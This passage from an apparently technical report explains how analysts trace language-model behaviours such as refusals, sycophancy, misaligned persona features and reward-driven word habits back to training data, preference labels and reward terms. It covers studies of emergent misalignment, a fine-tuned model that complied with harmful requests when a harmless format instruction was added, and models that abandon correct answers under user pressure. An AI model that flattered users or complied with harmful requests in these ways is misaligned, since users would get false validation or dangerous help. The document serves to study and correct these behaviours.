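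Analysts should attribute a behaviour separately for each stage of training, treating a change in the data or the loss, and probably also a learning rate restart, as the start of a new stage. They also have to say when they measure the behaviour. For example, a pretraining document might raise the refusal rate by 6 points at the end of pretraining but by 1 point in the model that users get. Both numbers are correct, and the later stages cause the difference. For a long run, attribution over the last few hundred updates is likely to be far more accurate than attribution over all of them, so it is sensible to start there if the behaviour appeared late.

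An analyst can find a change of sign by looking at the score from each checkpoint or segment before adding them up. Typically, large positive and negative scores add up to a total near zero. Scores that are always close to zero also change sign by chance, so the change should appear across a group of similar documents and in more than one training run. The direct test is to remove the group during one period in one run and during the other period in a separate run. If the sign does change, the behaviour measure will rise in one run and fall in the other.

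## Using prior knowledge to narrow the causes

Attributing a behaviour stage by stage multiplies the possible causes. A developer with 10,000 groups of documents and four stages of training has 40,000 effects to estimate, perhaps from a few hundred training runs. Many different explanations then fit the measurements perfectly, and the developer can choose between them only by using a prior, which is an assumption from outside the data.

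Suppose that adding two documents to the training data raises a model's refusal rate by 4 points, that their effects add up, and that nobody has tested either document alone. Effects of 4 and 0 fit this result, as do 2 and 2, or 10 and −6. An analyst who expects both effects to be similarly small will estimate 2 and 2. If the analyst instead expects a typical effect size of about 3 points for one document and 1 point for the other, the estimates are 3.6 and 0.4, because the credit is divided in proportion to the prior variances, which are 9 and 1. If only one document can matter, the effects are either 4 and 0 or 0 and 4, and the analyst cannot tell which from the data.

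### Priors in common methods

By Bayes' rule, the probability of an explanation after seeing the data is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the data if the explanation is true. Several of the methods described so far contain a prior, although their users rarely call it one.

The lasso chooses the most probable weights given the data, under a prior that gives each weight w a density proportional to exp(−|w|/b). This density has a sharp peak at zero and long tails, so it suits cases where most documents have no effect and a few have a large effect. For m runs with noise variance σ², a penalty of λ corresponds to b = 2σ²/(mλ).

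Damping corresponds to a Gaussian prior on the model's parameters, centred on their trained values. If the loss is an average of negative log-probabilities over N examples, damping of λ gives each parameter a prior variance of 1/(Nλ). Strong damping therefore means assuming that a change in the data would barely move the parameters.

Grouping documents by source builds in a prior assumption that documents from the same source have similar effects. The extreme version assigns the same effect to every document from a website. A more flexible version lets each document's effect vary around the website's average, so what the analyst learns about one page also affects the estimates for the others.

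### How much the prior changes the answer

Suppose an experiment finds that a group of documents raises the refusal rate by 4 points, with a standard error of 2. Before the experiment, the analyst thought the effect was probably near zero, and described this belief with a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation τ. If s is the standard error, the updated estimate is

measured effect × τ² / (τ² + s²)

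With τ = 1, the multiplier is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, and the estimate shrinks to 0.8 points. With τ = 4, the multiplier is 16/(16 + 4) = 0.8, so the same experiment gives an estimate of 3.2 points, four times as large.

The simplest way to report this sensitivity is to show the result under several priors, along with the quantity that matters for the decision. Here the developer will rewrite the documents if their effect is larger than 2 points.

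| Prior standard deviation | Estimate | 95% interval | Probability of an effect above 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | −1.0 to 2.6 | 9% |
| 2 | 2.0 | −0.8 to 4.8 | 50% |
| 4 | 3.2 | −0.3 to 6.7 | 75% |
| Unlimited | 4.0 | 0.1 to 7.9 | 84% |

It also helps to give the value of τ at which the decision would change. Here, the documents are more likely than not to have an effect above 2 points only if τ is greater than 2. A reader who thinks effects that large are rare can then disagree with the conclusion without redoing the analysis. More runs would reduce the disagreement. If sixteen times as many runs gave the same 4-point effect, the standard error would be 0.5, and the estimates with τ = 1 and τ = 4 would be 3.2 and 3.9.

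An analyst can estimate τ from earlier experiments. If the measured effects of many comparable groups have a variance of 5, and each has a standard error of 2, noise accounts for 4 of that variance and real differences for the other 1, so τ, the standard deviation of the real differences, is about 1. An analyst who chooses τ after seeing the 4-point result can get almost any estimate between 0 and 4.

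The same calculation works when the prior is centred on the average for a source. Suppose documents from one website raise refusals by 0.5 points on average, and their individual effects have a standard deviation of 1 around that average. A document with a measured effect of 4 ± 2 points then has an estimated effect of 0.5 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 1.2 points. This correction is sensible if the document is typical of the site, but it would hide the effect of a single poisoned page among a hundred ordinary ones.

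### Sampling around the trained model

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace the single trained model with a probability distribution over parameter settings. Let ℓ_i(θ) be the loss on training example i, and let β_i be its weight, normally 1. The distribution is

p(θ) ∝ exp(−Σ β_i ℓ_i(θ)) × prior(θ)

Settings with a low training loss are more probable, and the prior favours some regions over others. The influence of example i on a behaviour measure Y is the rate at which the average of Y changes with β_i. Differentiating the average gives

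dE[Y]/dβ_i = −(E[Yℓ_i] − E[Y]E[ℓ_i]) = −Cov(Y, ℓ_i)

No inverse Hessian appears. Lee and colleagues used the same kind of covariance to follow influence through training.

The earlier exercise of estimating the mean of 0, 1, 2 and 9 provides a check. With no prior, θ has a normal distribution with mean 3 and variance 1/4. Its covariance with the loss on the 9 is −1.5, so the predicted effect of removing the 9 is −1.5, the same as with an influence function. Adding a normal prior centred on 3, also with variance 1/4, halves the variance of θ and changes the prediction to −0.75, which is also the result that damping of 1 gave.

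For a neural network, Kreer and colleagues use a normal prior centred on the trained parameters:

prior(θ) ∝ exp(−(γ/2)‖θ − θ*‖²)

It assumes that the relevant alternatives lie close to the trained model and that every parameter is equally free to move, independently of the others. To a first approximation, the resulting score is a damped influence function. The exact covariance also includes curvature effects that a linear approximation leaves out.

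To estimate the covariance, an analyst runs many small training steps from the trained model, adding random noise to each and pulling the parameters back towards their starting point. The analyst records the losses on the training examples and the behaviour measure throughout. The method works for any differentiable network, while EK-FAC covers only certain kinds of layer, and it avoids the long initial computation needed to estimate curvature. For 400 training sequences and 18 queries, it was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC on the largest Pythia models tested. EK-FAC was five times faster on a small image network, and its initial computation matters less when there are many queries. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution* (2026), a later presentation of the work, lists about 50 million tokens and 3 billion parameters as the current limits.

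Kreer and colleagues tested the method by retraining an image classifier 100 times on random subsets of CIFAR-10, and repeated the experiment with five seeds. The method's linear datamodeling scores were close to those of EK-FAC, slightly higher on small subsets and slightly lower on large ones, and both methods beat TRAK and gradient similarity. However, the scores varied a lot between seeds, while the methods mostly agreed with each other within a seed. Kreer and colleagues suggest that either the datamodeling score is unreliable or influence functions in general miss the true effect of individual examples.

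The Bayesian method did worse on a language model, a 14-million-parameter Pythia fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, where it scored 0.110, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for gradient similarity. The standard deviations were all above 0.1, so the ranking is uncertain, but 0.110 was already the best result from a wide search over settings. Kreer and colleagues attribute the lower score to the difficulty of sampling and expect to close the gap.

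One of those settings is γ, the strength of the prior. In the image test it was 10,000, equivalent to a prior standard deviation of 0.01 for each parameter. A network retrained from scratch is unlikely to end up that close to the original, so this prior is better understood as a way of keeping the sampling local than as a belief about retraining. The image scores were stable over a wide range of settings, but the language-model scores were not, so studies that use the method on text should report results for several values of γ. Luo and colleagues add that score sizes aren't comparable between checkpoints, because the distribution changes with the checkpoint.

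Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, score whole sets of training examples by how much more uncertain an answer becomes without them. This method favours varied sets over sets of near-duplicates.

### Using concepts inside the model

Knowing how a model works internally can also narrow the search. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. A probe is a direction v in the space of activations that stands for a concept such as flattery. A simple way to find v is to subtract the average activations on ordinary responses from the average activations on flattering ones. The dot product v · a then measures how strongly the concept is present in the activations a.

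A sparse autoencoder is a second network that finds many directions at once, without labelled examples. It learns a long list of directions, called features, and is trained to reconstruct each set of activations from a few of them. One autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B has 131,000 features and uses 64 for each token. People or language models label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

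Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, put such a direction into the influence formula. An ordinary influence function asks which data made a particular output more likely, so it often returns documents that share incidental words with that output. Concept Influence uses the strength of the concept as the behaviour measure:

Y = v · a(x)

where a(x) is the activation vector on a test prompt x. Let J(x) contain the derivatives of the activations with respect to the parameters, and let g(z) be the gradient of the loss on training example z with respect to its activations. The chain rule gives ∇Y = J(x)ᵀv and ∇L(z) = J(z)ᵀg(z), so the influence of z is

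−vᵀ J(x) H⁻¹ J(z)ᵀ g(z)

Computing this takes as long as an ordinary influence function. Kowal and colleagues derive cheaper versions by simplifying it in steps:

1. Replace the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix, which leaves −vᵀ J(x) J(z)ᵀ g(z).
2. Replace J(x)J(z)ᵀ with the identity too, which leaves −v · g(z).
3. Approximate −g(z) by the activations on the training response minus those on the response the model would have written itself. The dot product of v with this difference is called the projection difference.
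4. Drop the model's own response, which leaves v · a(z), the vector filter.

The second step discards a lot of information, because the score no longer depends on the test prompt. The fourth step gives a high score to any response that expresses the concept, even if the model could learn little from it because it would have written it anyway. But the faster versions need only the original model, so a developer can use them before fine-tuning. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 seconds with the projection difference and 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence.

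Kowal and colleagues tested the rankings by fine-tuning models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on four datasets, covering offensive opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mistakes in mathematics. Half of each dataset was harmless. They removed the highest-ranked examples, retrained, and had a language model score the results for traits such as "evil". Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on every dataset and trait. The versions that need less compute did well when the fine-tuning data resembled the test questions, as with medical advice, but the vector filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematical mistakes.

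Training on only the top-ranked 10–20% of examples often produced a more "evil" model than training on the full dataset. This is partly expected, because a good ranking leaves out the harmless half. But for insecure code, the full dataset gave a score near 1 out of 100, while the selected examples gave a score about ten times higher.

The ranking of the methods changed on OpenAssistant, a real collection of conversations written by people. Fine-tuning on all of it raised a model's score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on the 5% of examples that the vector filter ranked safest also raised the benchmark score to 67, but raised the "evil" score only to 0.8. No other method, including Concept Influence, did as well. A simple measure of what the data contain may be enough when the harmful examples are openly harmful.

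### Tracing data to a mechanism

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) starts from a part of the network whose function researchers already know, such as an induction head. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to the current one, and an induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns.

To measure the behaviour, the researchers use how much a chosen attention head raises the score of the correct next token in repeated sequences of random tokens. They calculate influence using only that head's parameters, which greatly reduces the computation, and only for training data from the period when the head is forming. For the 14-million-parameter Pythia model, this meant scoring about a million text sequences from 1,000 training steps.

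The top sequences were full of repeated structure, such as XML files, LaTeX, program code, database rows and meaningless strings of the same few characters. To test whether these sequences mattered, Chen and colleagues retrained Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters. Blocking learning from the top sequences, at most 10% of the data, delayed or weakened the head, and adding extra copies made it form sooner. The same changes to random sequences had little effect. The selected sequences also worked better than a control set with the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens, so simple repetition doesn't fully explain the result.

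The data affected how fast the induction head formed more than whether it formed. With or without the top sequences, the models eventually reached similar scores. The head continued to develop even when Chen and colleagues blocked learning from a random 95% of the sequences in the period. The cause of induction heads is therefore spread across many sequences, even though the top 10% accounted for up to half of the total positive influence.

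Chen and colleagues also had a language model describe the patterns in the top 2,000 sequences and write programs to generate similar text. Adding this synthetic text raised the head's score at the end of the period from 0.432 to 0.485 in the smallest model and from 0.508 to 0.558 in the largest. They also traced heads in OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters but did not retrain those models, so the causal evidence comes only from very small models.

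Restricting the calculation to one head imposes a strong prior. It leaves out any effect that reaches the head through earlier components, such as heads that attend to the previous token. In the 160-million-parameter model, some heads also stopped doing induction while others took over, so an analyst who tracked only one head could wrongly conclude that the model had lost the ability.

Refusals have no equally well-understood attention head. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) instead uses 75 features from a sparse autoencoder to predict how likely a 3-billion-parameter Llama model is to begin with "I can't". For each of 200 fine-tuning examples, it then estimates how one update on that example would change the features' weights in this prediction. Retraining without the examples that mainly affected unintended features improved accuracy by up to 4.5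 points.

The prediction was weak. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, it identified refusals with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for always giving the more common answer. It beat the baseline by more on a balanced set of harmful prompts, scoring 63.9% against 50%. An analyst should check this accuracy before tracing anything to the features, because if they predict refusal poorly, data that changes them may not change refusal.

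### When documents only match a feature

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origins of emergent misalignment in pretraining. They fine-tuned four open-weight models on good and bad advice, and used sparse autoencoders to find features that were more active after training on the bad advice. They then selected promising features and added them to the activations of well-behaved models, a technique called steering. About a fifth of the selected features made the models give misaligned answers, while randomly chosen features almost never did. One feature in Gemma 3 27B, associated with attempts to bring out an "evil" assistant, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice.

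Steering is good evidence that these features can cause the behaviour. To find out where the features came from, Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated each feature. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic commentary.

This ranking does not show that the documents created the features. A story about a villain would activate a villain feature even if the model had never trained on that story. The models' pretraining data is secret, so the web documents came from another corpus, and nobody knows whether the models had seen them. Vetter and colleagues say they have not established causation. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, knew the training data and retrained without the sequences they suspected.

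Vetter and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning on such documents could cause misalignment. Training on cleaned-up versions of human-written documents gave at most 4.6% misaligned answers, with 32% of answers incoherent. They then had a language model write new prompts and responses inspired by the same documents. Training on these gave up to 10.8% misaligned answers, with 5% incoherent. In Gemma 3 27B, the highest rate was 10.4%, while similar material inspired by random documents gave 4.0% at the same learning rate. The subject matter therefore contributed, but so did the conversational format or the machine-written style. All runs used a single seed, and none changed pretraining.

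### Diagrams of the training pipeline

Some prior knowledge concerns the order and structure of training itself. A causal diagram records it by drawing an arrow from each factor to whatever it can directly affect. For the helpline example, the diagram is

polite wording ← share of helpline text → medical content → medical caution

No path follows the arrows from polite wording to caution, so under this diagram changing the wording would not affect caution. The two are still correlated because the share of helpline text affects both. The diagram also implies that politeness and caution should be unrelated among mixtures with the same medical content, which an analyst can check. If they are related, the diagram is missing an arrow.

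Timing rules out some arrows for certain. Reinforcement learning can't have created a refusal rate that was already 20% at the end of pretraining, although it may have kept the rate from falling. A document that a filter removed before training can't have affected the model directly. It may have done so indirectly, however, if developers used it to train an older model that wrote some of the fine-tuning answers:

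document → older model → synthetic answers → final model

The diagram also shows which variables not to control for. Pretraining data affects the rollouts a model writes, which affect its rewards and later updates. An analyst who wants the full effect of a pretraining document should not compare only models with similar rollouts, since that would remove any effect that passes through the rollouts. Comparing only models that a company chose to release can also mislead. If either polite data or mathematics data can make a model good enough to release, released models with little polite data will tend to have a lot of mathematics data, even if the two were unrelated in the original mixtures.

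Even with a diagram, it can be unclear which path carries an effect, as in the induction experiments. When Chen and colleagues removed repetitive text, the induction head weakened and the model became worse at using earlier text to predict later text. They take this as causal evidence that the head supports the ability, while allowing for hidden confounders. But repetitive text might also improve the ability through other parts of the network, and removing the text would block that path as well as the one through the head. Disabling the head in a trained model better isolates its contribution, and Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which doing so made models worse at learning from examples in a prompt.

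### Causes outside the list

If an analyst gives the true cause a prior probability of zero, no amount of data can raise it. Suppose an analyst thinks two sources, A and B, are equally likely to have caused a behaviour, and leaves out a third source, C. The observed results would have a probability of 0.02 if A were the cause, 0.01 if B were, and 0.5 if C were. The analyst calculates a 67% probability that A is the cause. Had the analyst given C a prior probability of 5% and split the rest equally between A and B, C's probability would have risen to 64% and A's would have been 24%.

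The warning sign in this example is that both listed causes fit the results badly. Comparing A only with B hides this, so an analyst should also check how well the favoured explanation predicts the results of new runs. The analyst can also remove all the listed causes at once. If the behaviour remains, something outside the list is enough to produce it.

Listing candidate causes by topic is especially risky. A list of subjects that might improve mathematical reasoning would have left out the opening word "Okay", and the villain documents had the right subject but not the form that produced misalignment. A prior can also rank a true cause lower without excluding it. *FrED* (2026) ranks training examples by the product of a likelihood and a prior that penalises examples with many close neighbours, so that generic material doesn't crowd out distinctive examples. If a thousand near-copies of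 a document together caused a behaviour, this prior would lower all their scores.

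## Tracing behaviour to preference data and rewards

A list of suspect documents can also miss the cause of a behaviour when that cause isn't a document. In preference training and reinforcement learning, the same text can make a behaviour more or less likely, depending on its score. For example, a polite refusal makes refusals more likely if it is the preferred response in a pair and less likely if it is the rejected one. The training factor to change may therefore be a label, a term in the reward, or the rule that produced thousands of labels.

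In DPO, the loss for a pair with preferred response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻ is

−log σ(m), where m = β [log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))]

Here π is the probability that the model gives to a response, π_ref is the probability that it gave before DPO, β is a constant, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The gradient is

−β (1 − σ(m)) [∇log π(y⁺) − ∇log π(y⁻)]

The update depends on the difference between the two responses, and whatever they have in common largely cancels. Switching the label reverses the sign of that difference, so at the start of training it should change the model about twice as much as deleting the pair.

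In reinforcement learning, scores matter relative to other scores. A common algorithm, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several rollouts for each prompt and gives each one an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

The update then changes the log-probability of each rollout in proportion to its advantage. Suppose four rollouts all solve a problem and earn a reward of 1, and a bonus for style adds 0.1 to one of them. That rollout's advantage is 1.73, and each of the others has an advantage of −0.58. A bonus of 0.001 would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. A minor reward term can therefore determine the whole update when the main reward is the same for every rollout. The update also tends to raise the probability of every token in the rollout that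 earned the bonus, including words that had nothing to do with the bonus.

Each updated model generates the next rollouts, so early effects of training alter the later data. If each round of training multiplies the odds of some phrase by 1.05, the phrase goes from 0.1% of responses to about 12% in 100 rounds, although no single round looks unusual. An investigator who searches the last few batches will find the phrase in many responses, largely because of rewards given much earlier.

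### The goblin case

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation into ChatGPT's increasing use of creature words. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The rise did not seem alarming at the time. The company noticed a bigger rise with GPT-5.4. In a second analysis, it found that creature words were especially common when users had selected the "Nerdy" personality, which adds instructions to the prompt.

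Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of "goblin" mentions. The rate of mentions per response was therefore

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

times as high with the setting as without it.

This figure compares two ways of using a finished model, so it doesn't identify a cause in training. The Nerdy prompt told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language", which might lead even a model with ordinary training to mention goblins. People who choose the setting may also talk more about fantasy games. OpenAI reasonably argues that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly, but the prompt and the users remain possible explanations. Separating their effects from those of training would require giving the same questions and prompt to a version of the model from before the personality training.

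OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to give higher scores to rollouts with either word, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked.

Comparing rollouts for the same task gives much better evidence than the 78-fold difference, because it removes differences between tasks. The result also points to a reward term that developers can change. It doesn't show that the word itself raised the score, because rollouts that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways. Replacing "goblin" with a plain word and scoring the same rollout again would test that. Training would have made the word more common either way, since it appeared in high-scoring rollouts, but the answer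 affects how to fix the problem. If the reward responds to playfulness in general, penalising goblins may just lead the model to mention other creatures instead, and OpenAI did later find mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the mentions came from other conversations. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the prompt, and found that both rates grew by nearly the same proportion. For rare words, this means training added about the same amount to their log-probability in both settings, as expected if rewarding a word in one context makes it more likely everywhere. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training. However, anything else in the run that favoured goblins in general could also have raised both rates together, and only a run without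 the Nerdy reward could rule that out.

Rollouts can also come back as training data. OpenAI describes a loop in which developers reuse rewarded rollouts for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model more likely to produce the same words again. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The path from the reward to a later model is then

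Nerdy reward → model that mentions goblins → saved rollouts → fine-tuning data → later model

Removing the reward from the later model's training would not remove the fine-tuning examples' effect on its behaviour. An attribution method applied only to the later model might correctly identify those examples but miss the reward that produced them.

OpenAI made several changes that test different things. It retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking then fell. The model's parameters had not changed, so the fall shows the effect of the prompt. The fall was also predictable from the usage figures. If Nerdy users had moved to the average rate of everyone else, mentions would have dropped by about 66%.

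OpenAI removed the reward from training and filtered out data with creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 although it never launched with the Nerdy setting. The increase shows that the habit no longer needed the prompt. It is unclear whether the reward or the recycled rollouts sustained the habit, because OpenAI reports no run that had one without the other. Training four versions of the model, one for each combination of with or without the reward and with or without the examples that were filtered out, would separate their effects. OpenAI also added an instruction to Codex never to mention these animals "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, but an instruction like this can suppress the words whatever caused them.

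OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) discusses an earlier case, which involved several changes at once. An update to GPT-4o, released on 25 April 2025, made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. Its early assessment, quoted by Willison (2025), was that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes a further explanation, that the changes had weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. If that is right, testing the main reward alone would not have revealed the problem. A factorial experiment on the reward terms could have shown which change was responsible, but withdrawing the whole update could not.

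### Ranking preference pairs by activations

Preference pairs form a fixed dataset that developers can search and edit. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) studied the 378,341 pairs that the Allen Institute used for DPO on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The institute had sampled responses from 20 language models and used GPT-4o to grade them. The highest-graded response became the preferred one, and a randomly chosen other response became the rejected one.

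The method compares the model from just before DPO with the model from just after it:

1. Take a prompt that the two models answer differently.
2. Feed both answers through the earlier model and average its activations over the tokens of each answer.
3. Subtract the average for the old answer from the average for the new one. The result is a direction that represents the change in behaviour.
4. For each preference pair, subtract the earlier model's average activations on the rejected response from those on the preferred response.
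5. Rank the pairs by the cosine of the angle between the two differences.

A preference pair with a high score should push the model in the direction its behaviour changed, and one with a strongly negative score should push it the opposite way.

An investigator can use the same scores without knowing in advance which behaviour to look for. Xiao and Aranguri calculated them for random user prompts and training pairs, then grouped prompts and pairs with similar score patterns. One group reflected a habit of bolding headings. Another reflected longer replies to greetings, which had grown from about 20 tokens to 34. A third contained harmful requests that the model had refused before DPO and answered afterwards, along with training pairs in which the preferred response complied and the rejected one refused.

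Many of these requests came with a harmless formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit. On 120 real prompts of this kind, the model almost never responded harmfully before DPO, but did so 7.6% of the time afterwards. Without the extra instruction, it still refused nearly always, which is probably why standard safety tests had missed the problem. The group also included general harmful requests, and Goodfire's post on the same research, *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, doesn't claim that grouping alone would have revealed the exact trigger.

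To find the responsible pairs, Xiao and Aranguri averaged the direction over 150 new prompts that produced the behaviour. Adding this direction to the earlier model's activations raised its rate of harmful responses from zero to 29% when the format instruction was present, but had little effect without it. They then ranked all the pairs, removed the top-ranked ones or switched their labels, and repeated DPO from the same starting point. They compared the method with LESS, which ranks pairs by gradient similarity, and with a language-model judge that scored how much more toxic the preferred response was than the rejected one. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses after retraining. The original data gave 7.6%.

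| Ranking | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Switch 3,000 | Switch 12,000 | Switch 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 5.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 6.4 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| Gradients (LESS) | 3.8 | 3.1 | 5.8 | 6.7 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Judge | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| Random | 6.8 | 8.2 | 6.7 | 7.7 | 5.2 | 5.0 |

Removing the 30,000 pairs ranked highest using activations lowered the rate by 63%, and switching their labels lowered it by 78%. The highest-ranked pairs look like labelling errors. In one, the user asked for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, and the preferred response provided it. The errors may all come from the grading, which ranked some compliant answers above refusals.

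Switching 30,000 random labels lowered the rate to 5.0%, so part of the 78% fall could be a general effect of corrupting 8% of the labels. Switching the chosen labels lowered the rate by 67% relative to that control. Switching either chosen or random labels also reduced accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 72.5% to about 68%, while removing pairs did not clearly reduce it.

The intervals that Xiao and Aranguri report account for variation from the choice of prompts but not from the training seed. The three runs with random removals gave rates between 6.7% and 8.2%, which suggests that retraining alone can move the result by a percentage point or more. The large falls are well beyond that variation, but the difference between activations and the judge at 30,000 removals (2.9% against 3.6%) is within it. Seed noise may also help explain why switching 12,000 labels chosen by the activation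 ranking had much less effect than removing the same pairs, although theory predicts the opposite. Xiao and Aranguri suggest instead that a minimum number of corrected pairs is needed.

The best method also depended on the number of pairs changed. Removing 3,000 pairs, less than 1% of the data, halved the harmful rate when either the judge or the gradients were used to select them. Selecting pairs by activations worked less well. The gradient ranking became less effective between 12,000 and 30,000 removals, perhaps because gradients are a noisy guide to pairs that don't closely resemble the test prompts.

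Ranking all the pairs with activations took 12 processor-hours and cost about 30 dollars. LESS took 128 hours and cost 320 dollars, and the judge cost 500 dollars. These figures exclude the search for the 150 prompts, for which Xiao and Aranguri generated 100 responses to each of 8,000 prompts from each model, both with and without a format instruction. Judging these 3.2 million responses could easily cost more than judging the training pairs directly, so using activations saves money only for someone who already has a suitable set of prompts or wants to reuse the direction.

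The researchers also tried removing whole sources. They chose the four language models whose preferred responses were most overrepresented near the top of a ranking, and removed every pair that included a response from any of them. With a variant of the activation method, this lowered the harmful rate to 1.2%. Because this also removed at least a quarter of the dataset, a fair comparison would need a run that excludes four randomly chosen models.

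### A trait spread across the preference set

Some behaviours don't come from a small set of bad preference pairs. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. They used 1,000 factual questions and 11 objections, from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model admit its mistake. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 abandoned correct answers 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after it, and the rate stayed about the same through reinforcement learning.

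The preference data did not obviously favour giving in to the user. Only 4% of the pairs involved conversations with several turns, and the user made a factual correction in only 11 pairs. A judge found that preferred and rejected responses agreed with the user about equally often. When just one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, that response was preferred only 10.6% of the time.

In nearly half the pairs, however, Qwen3-32B had written the preferred response and the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one. The larger model was 22.5 times as likely to give in under pressure. When Blank and colleagues trained a model on these pairs alone, it gave in 35% of the time. When they switched all the labels, it gave in 0.6% of the time, well below the rate before DPO.

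The DPO loss suggests an explanation. If model C writes every preferred response and model R every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is log(p_C(y)/p_R(y)), where p_C and p_R are the probabilities that the two models give to response y. DPO represents a reward as β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Setting the two equal, apart from a constant, gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × (p_C(y)/p_R(y))^(1/β)

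Training therefore moves the model towards whatever C does more than R. The formula applies only to the prompts in the dataset, so it takes an experiment to find out whether the change carries over to arguments about factual questions.

Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on preferred and rejected responses written by different pairs of teacher models. The log ratio of the two teachers' rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone raised the rate less than half as much as DPO did, which fits the idea that the contrast between preferred and rejected responses matters. Six other preference-training methods raised the rate at least as much as DPO.

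Larger teachers tended to give in more, so teachers that differed in sycophancy usually differed in ability too, and the correlation can't fully separate the two. Comparing teachers with similar ability but different rates of giving in would be a stronger test.

About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to reproduce the full effect, so a developer could discard more than 70% of the dataset at random without changing the behaviour. This helps to explain why removing 60,000 pairs with Xiao and Aranguri's method did not help. Roughly 200,000 pairs remained, enough to produce the effect even if the method had removed the most influential ones. The choice of teachers is the useful training factor here, and a developer can change it for the whole dataset at once.

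### When the model writes its own data

One way to avoid the feedback between updates and later rollouts is to study a single round of training at a time, as Hu, Wu and colleagues did in *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025). They use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that alternates between collecting a batch of rollouts and training on it for several updates. Within a round the batch is fixed, so they can apply TracIn to each record in it. To represent success they use

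f(θ) = average of log π_θ(a | s) × Â(s, a)

Here a is an action the model took in situation s, and Â is the estimated advantage, meaning how much better the action was than expected. Records that raise f should help the model earn more reward.

In a simple game of crossing a frozen lake, the records that most harmed learning were often those with wrong advantage estimates, such as a bad move with a positive score. Hu and colleagues then filtered out harmful records in every round. Across several games and control tasks, this reduced the number of rounds needed to match ordinary training by 20% to 67%, while removing random records made training worse. When they trained a 2.7-billion-parameter language model to be less toxic, filtering removed about half of the data and cut the total running time to roughly a quarter.

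These results show that the scores are useful for choosing data, but Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a clear counterfactual meaning.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, try to supply one by following a record's effect through later rounds. Their calculation resembles unrolled differentiation, with an extra term for the way that a changed model collects different data. With a single parameter and new data before every update, each update multiplies an early difference by

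1 − η(h − c)

where η is the learning rate, h is the curvature and c measures how strongly the new rollouts reinforce the difference. Feedback therefore acts like lower curvature. In the earlier example with η = 0.1 and h = 1, a c of 0.9 would raise the share of the difference left after 50 updates from 0.5% to 61%, and a c above 1 would make the difference grow.

The feedback in the experiments was much weaker than this. Liu and colleagues removed random subsets of data in two simulated robot tasks and retrained the model for two rounds. In the second round, the altered model collected its own rollouts. The linear datamodeling scores were as follows.

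| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| Following later updates only | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| Following later updates and new data | 0.192 | 0.218 |

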